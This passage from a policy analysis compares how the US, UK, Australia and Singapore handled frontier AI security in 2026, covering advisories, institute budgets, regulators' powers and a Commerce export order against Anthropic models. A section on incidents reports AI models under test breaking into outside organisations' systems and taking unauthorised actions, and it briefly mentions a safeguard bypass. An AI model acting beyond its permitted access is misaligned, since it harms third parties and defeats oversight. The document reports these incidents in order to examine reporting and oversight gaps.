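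Within a week of the directive, on 16 June, FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that providers would have to adopt matching rules by the same December date. Separate bodies can evidently act together when one of them has issued a clear rule. However, neither rule binds a hospital, and CISA could only encourage other organisations to follow its example.

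Singapore's duties came later but cover private companies that run essential services. In July the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) announced an updated code for the owners of critical systems, citing frontier AI as one reason. Some of the code's duties extend to systems connected to the critical ones, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure*. The code took effect on 29 July 2026, but most of the new obligations apply only from 29 July 2027. This delay is less worrying because the agency could already give owners binding directions and had written to all of their boards on 5 May to ask for a review of their risks.

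Australia's position depends on what counts as binding. iTnews described the Home Affairs advisory as mandatory for government bodies, but the Australian Government's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* defines such advisories as "guidance products" that help departments apply the framework. The framework itself is mandatory, and it already required departments to reach the second maturity level for software updates. The advisory therefore seems to have pressed departments to meet existing duties more than it created new ones. Home Affairs issued the framework's next set of requirements on 1 July, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), but it does so every year. Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reported that APRA proposed no new standards for banks and insurers at the time of its letter.

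Britain does not appear to have created a new duty in response to the model. Comparing countries only by their new rules is slightly unfair to those that already had good ones. But the comparison shows that a published warning and a legal obligation can be months apart, even when one agency is responsible for both.

### Where agencies contradicted each other

The clearest contradiction was within the US Defense Department. In February 2026 Anthropic had asked the department not to use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). By April the NSA, which is part of the same department, was using Mythos Preview. An official elsewhere who wanted the model for defence would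 have had conflicting signals from the Pentagon and the NSA. Merging the civilian bodies would not have prevented this, because the disagreement arose within a single department.

In Australia, the advice from Home Affairs and ASD is mostly compatible, though it seems to conflict at first. Home Affairs advised that departments could manage without the most advanced models, while ASD encouraged using AI to find flaws. ASD's companion guidance reconciled the two by putting basic security first and AI tools in the medium term.

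The sharper conflict over practical advice was between countries. In April ASD suggested that organisations consider installing every update regardless of its severity rating, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. CISA took nearly the opposite approach in June. At the agency it studied, more than 60% of flaws could wait for the next upgrade, which would free staff to repair the worst ones quickly. ASD's approach is safer for an organisation that can install updates automatically, while CISA's suits one with thousands of old systems and too few staff. Twelve days after the directive, both agencies asked leaders in a joint statement to speed up updates and to prioritise them. The statement was general enough to cover either approach, so a hospital company operating in both countries would still have had to choose between them.

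### Incidents that began inside the tests

Governments learned of Mythos Preview from public news. In the incidents of July to September 2026, models under test entered real systems belonging to outside organisations, and officials depended on companies to discover and report the problem.

| Incident | When it became known | Government body told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter another company's systems | July | Unclear |
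| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | 30 July | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions during a UK AISI test | 4 August | The UK AISI ran the test |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | 9 September | Unclear |

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure came days after OpenAI's. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified the three organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The company took only a week from first suspicion to publication, but it is much less clear which officials heard about the incidents, or when.

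The fourth incident, from January 2026, took far longer to find. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to look through about 141,000 records, missed it. Anthropic said that in August, while assembling more records for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, it found some that the search had left out. The discovery supports Landau's argument for a second set of eyes, since Anthropic found the error while preparing for an outside check. But the check took place because Anthropic chose to share its records, and no agency had ordered it.

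None of the four countries clearly gave a public body the duty to investigate a developer over incidents like these. The 2022 American law covers reports to CISA from operators of critical services, so it would not generally require an AI company to report on its own test. The FBI can investigate a break-in but can choose which cases to pursue. California requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, but the definition depends largely on death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer. An intrusion that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

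The position was similar in other countries. Singapore's Commissioner of Cybersecurity may investigate an attack on an ordinary company but does not have to. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office might have had a role if a model had reached personal data. The Australian government reviewed how its agencies had handled the Medicare incident, but only because it chose to. OpenAI had told officials about that intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened.

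That delay is longer than the 62 days between Australia's first advice on Mythos Preview and CISA's. The Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Faster coordination between agencies could not have shortened either delay, because agencies can't respond to something that nobody has found or told them about. A reporting duty on developers would help with delays like the Medicare one, but it would do less for delays like the Opus 4.6 one unless developers also had to check their test records properly.

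The August incident raises a different problem for supporters of a single body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its test and then reported what the model had done. The institute deserves credit for reporting it. But if one agency held all six AI security tasks, it would have to examine its own testing methods after such an incident. Aviation authorities and accident investigators are often separate for this reason, and a government could separate AI testing from investigation in the same way.

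The existing advice on agents did not fit these cases well either. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses, give agents as few permissions as possible and have people approve important actions. That advice is sound for a company that buys an agent, but a laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability needs rules for the test itself, such as an independent check that the test is cut off from other people's systems.

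### How much two cases can prove

The Mythos response counts against the broad claim that dividing responsibility slows a government down, because Australia published advice first despite having three main agencies under three ministers. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that an agency acts quickly when a task is clearly its own and slowly when several departments or governments must agree. ASD took two days to publish its advice, while the joint statement came on day 76. The comparison is imperfect because a technical notice and a joint statement to company boards are different kinds of work.

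The countries also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of divided responsibility. The United States had more agencies involved, but it also had a weakened CISA, a legal dispute with Anthropic and responsibility for policy towards the domestic AI industry. Any of these could have delayed its public advice. American agencies may also have warned power companies and banks privately, in which case the published dates make the response look slower than it was.

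The four responses were not independent of one another either. Australia used Britain's test results, and ASD said it was following developments in close consultation with its Five Eyes partners. Singapore is outside that partnership and does not have full access to its intelligence, so its advice on day 8 is arguably a better result than the two-day figure for Australia. However, Singapore could read what ASD had already published. If Britain had not tested the model, the same Australian arrangements would have looked weaker.

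An early advisory does not prove that a country is well defended. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited known weaknesses, so defence depended on whether organisations had repaired them. A country that published an advisory on day 2 could still repair its systems more slowly than one that published on day 64, for example if its hospitals take months to install an urgent update. CISA's directive sets deadlines for federal agencies, and auditors can measure whether the agencies meet them. Similar measurements for hospitals in all four countries would be much better evidence than advisory dates of whether divided responsibility weakens a response.

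## Whether money and legal powers matter more than the number of bodies

When Mythos Preview appeared, CISA had recently lost about a third of its staff. Later in 2026, officials usually learned that an AI model had broken into a real system only because its developer had checked and reported it. Merging agencies would have solved neither problem. This suggests a rival explanation, that AI security is weak where the responsible bodies are small and can't compel anyone, however many of them there are.

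### What the four institutes cost

The table gives yearly budgets in US dollars at the exchange rates of 31 December 2025, when a pound was worth about $1.35 and an Australian dollar about $0.67.

| Institute | Yearly budget | In US dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10–11 million | $10–11 million | 3 cents |
| UK AISI | £60 million | $81 million | About $1.20 |
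| Australian AISI | A$7.45 million | $5 million | 18 cents |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | About A$11 million (unofficial) | $7 million | About $1.20 |

The US Congress allowed NIST to spend "up to $10,000,000" on the centre in 2026, according to a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, but set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million. That is barely more than the $10 million Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024/25, although the models the centre tests have improved a great deal since then.

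The British figure comes from DSIT (2025), which planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. This is a 9% cut before inflation, although DSIT said the money was enough to maintain current operations. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, and the government has since abolished the department.

Australian sources differ on the institute's funding. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million for setting it up, while Weatherall gives A$29.4 million over four years. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported almost A$30 million in each of the four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The A$7.9 million figure makes sense only if the A$30 million was the four-year total.

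Singapore's figure is the least certain. Weatherall gives about A$11 million a year, but the government doesn't appear to have published a budget for the institute. Araujo and colleagues listed $37 million in set-up funding from 2022 for the Digital Trust Centre, which houses the institute. Spread over five years, that would almost exactly match Weatherall's figure. If Weatherall's figure is based on that funding, it also includes money for the centre's other research.

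Testing a model costs roughly the same whether a country has six million residents or 340 million, so an institute's total budget is a better guide to what it can do than its budget per resident. The budget per resident indicates how much effort a government is making. Singapore's is about the same as Britain's, but Singapore has less than a tenth of the money to spend on tests.

### What the budgets leave out

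CAISI can draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $56 million and 93 positions for all the agency's AI work in 2026, or about $600,000 per position, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, CAISI's own budget would pay for about 18 people, while the UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

A much larger omission from the table is the signals intelligence agencies. The United States publishes its total national intelligence budget, tens of billions of dollars a year, but keeps the NSA's share secret. Britain publishes a single combined budget for its three main intelligence agencies. Australia is more open, and in 2022 it announced a ten-year expansion of ASD worth A$9.9 billion. On average, that programme costs more in three days than the Australian AISI does in a year. Nobody outside these agencies can tell how much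 of their money goes on AI, so the table can't show which country spends most on AI security.

The developers spend far more than any of the institutes. Weatherall reports that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or about $52 million a day. The four institutes' combined yearly budgets would cover about two days of OpenAI's spending.

Extra money would probably improve testing quickly by letting governments hire more testers. In April 2026 a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and its testing centre. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) sets out their argument that the government needs sound test methods before it can regulate AI effectively. In Australia, Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*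 proposed giving the country's institute up to A$100 million a year, which would bring it close to the British one.

A larger budget would not have reversed the decision to stop publishing CAISSI's evaluations. Singapore also could not have paid for access to test Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic decided who received it.

### Who can compel a developer

None of the four countries has a law that clearly lets a public body demand any frontier model for testing before release. Existing powers come mostly from laws about exports, personal data, online harm and computer networks.

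| | Demand access before release | Delay or stop a release | Order a fix | Fine a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal power | Commerce Department, under the Export Control Reform Act 2018, though its authority is disputed | Commerce can make a fix a condition of lifting a control | Commerce, for breaking an export control; California's attorney general can seek fines under the state's frontier AI law |
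| United Kingdom | No general power | No general power | Data protection regulator, under the Data Protection Act 2018, if the fault concerns personal data | The same regulator; Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act 2023, for services the Act covers |
| Australia | No general power | No general power | Privacy regulator, under the Privacy Act 1988, if the fault concerns personal data | Courts, at the request of the privacy regulator or, under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner |
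| Singapore | No general power | No general power | Commissioner of Cybersecurity, under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, after a serious incident; privacy regulator | Privacy regulator, under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 |

The data protection powers are strong but narrow. If a chatbot exposes its users' conversations, a privacy regulator can order its maker to handle them differently. The regulator could do little about a model that handles personal data perfectly but can take over a hospital's network. The Singaporean commissioner's power to order repairs is closer to what AI security needs, but it mainly covers the computers involved in an incident, which usually don't belong to the company that built the model.

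The European Union has given a public body wider powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission works through its AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues described in 2024 as having a much broader and stronger mandate than the British, American and Japanese institutes.

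### How the Commerce Department switched off two models

In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. This showed how much a government can do with a power it already has. The Congressional Research Service mentions the suspension only briefly, and suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance.

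Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and the same underlying model to a small group of defenders as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found how to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government telling it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

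The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

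Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check, and the letter had given no details of the government's concern.

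### Whether the order was lawful

The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

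Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could examine its legal basis. Commerce had cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from any country.

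A deeper problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau itself said in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not count as its release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude the finished programs that people run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them.

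Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, because the law had not traditionally covered it. The letter also restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. The order's legal basis for banning all use by foreigners therefore looks weak.

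No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore try the same approach again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

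### What Commerce got in return

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune reported. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to tell officials about malicious use of its models, find and deal with security problems itself, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

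Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks harmless programming requests more often too. CAISSI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff to help with tests and computing power for research.

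These concessions support the argument that powers matter. Commerce obtained a technical fix and promises of better access within three weeks, although no law expressly allowed it to order either. The UK AISI, with about eight times CAISI's budget, could only have asked for them. Commerce acted within three days of the release, despite the number of American agencies.

The case also shows the drawbacks of using a power that Congress designed for something else. An export control can keep foreign researchers from using a model, but it can't stop American criminals. The June order cut off everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer with that ability might comply with a similar order and still leave the model available to every American. The ban also covered foreign employees who might have helped to repair the safeguards.

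The value of a legal power depends on the technical judgement behind it. The bureau and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, but it isn't publicly known whether the bureau asked CAISI to check Amazon's report before sending the letter. Testing would have been more useful before the shutdown than after it. It might have shown, as Anthropic found, that weaker models could do the same things, or it might have confirmed the government's fears and made the order much more credible.

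Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. According to Rozenshtein, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, shortly before the letter arrived. A large developer can afford the lawyers and testers this process requires, so its support doesn't show that a small competitor would find the process fair. Still, developers' opposition is evidently not the only thing preventing Congress from passing a law.

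Australia and Singapore could not impose an order like the American one on a developer abroad. They can punish a company that does business in their territory or stop it from selling there, but the company might give up a market of 28 million or six million people rather than comply. Britain is a larger market, but the most important frontier developers selling there are also American. The June letter cut off users in Australia, Singapore and Britain, and none of their governments had a formal say.

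### Whether one visible agency would get more

Supporters of a single body can accept that money and powers matter and still argue for a merger. A minister can request funding more easily for one well-known agency than for small teams in six places, and legislators may prefer to give a new power to a body whose purpose they understand. If that body fails, everyone can also see that it needs more money or powers.

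The UK AISI's example supports the part of this argument about money. Araujo and colleagues recorded about £100 million for its work until 2030, and a year later DSIT planned £240 million for four years. The institute's public results probably helped justify the increase. But the British government has still not given the institute any power over developers, so its visibility seems to have helped it get funding much more than legal powers.

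CAISI's prominence did not protect its directors or its publications, but the centre did better than less prominent work at NIST in the administration's budget request for 2027. The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratories overall by about $115 million and its work on cyber security and privacy by $4.5 million. Congress does not have to grant the request. The House's version of the budget gave the laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted, and in November ABC News was still reporting the centre's budget as $10 million a year.

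Opponents reply that a visible agency is easier to cut. The best example is CISA, which was well known and had a clear mission but still lost many of its staff. Its former director had publicly contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and some Republicans had wanted to shrink the agency because of its work on election misinformation. An agency that publishes inconvenient findings about a president's favourite companies could make similar enemies. The NSA, by contrast, has kept a very large budget with little public discussion of its AI work. But small offices are also vulnerable, because a minister can close one without many people noticing.

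New powers seem to result more from incidents than from how a government organises its agencies. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, days after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Albanese announced Australia's regulator after the intrusion into the Medicare statistics website. Neither country had a single AI security body to campaign for the change.

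Australia may soon have strong powers but too little money, the opposite of Britain's problem. The planned regulator would depend on the Australian AISI to check models. On its present budget of about US$5 million a year, the institute could not test every frontier model on sale in Australia as thoroughly as the UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers would then have a legal duty to submit their models to an institute that might not be able to tell which ones were dangerous.
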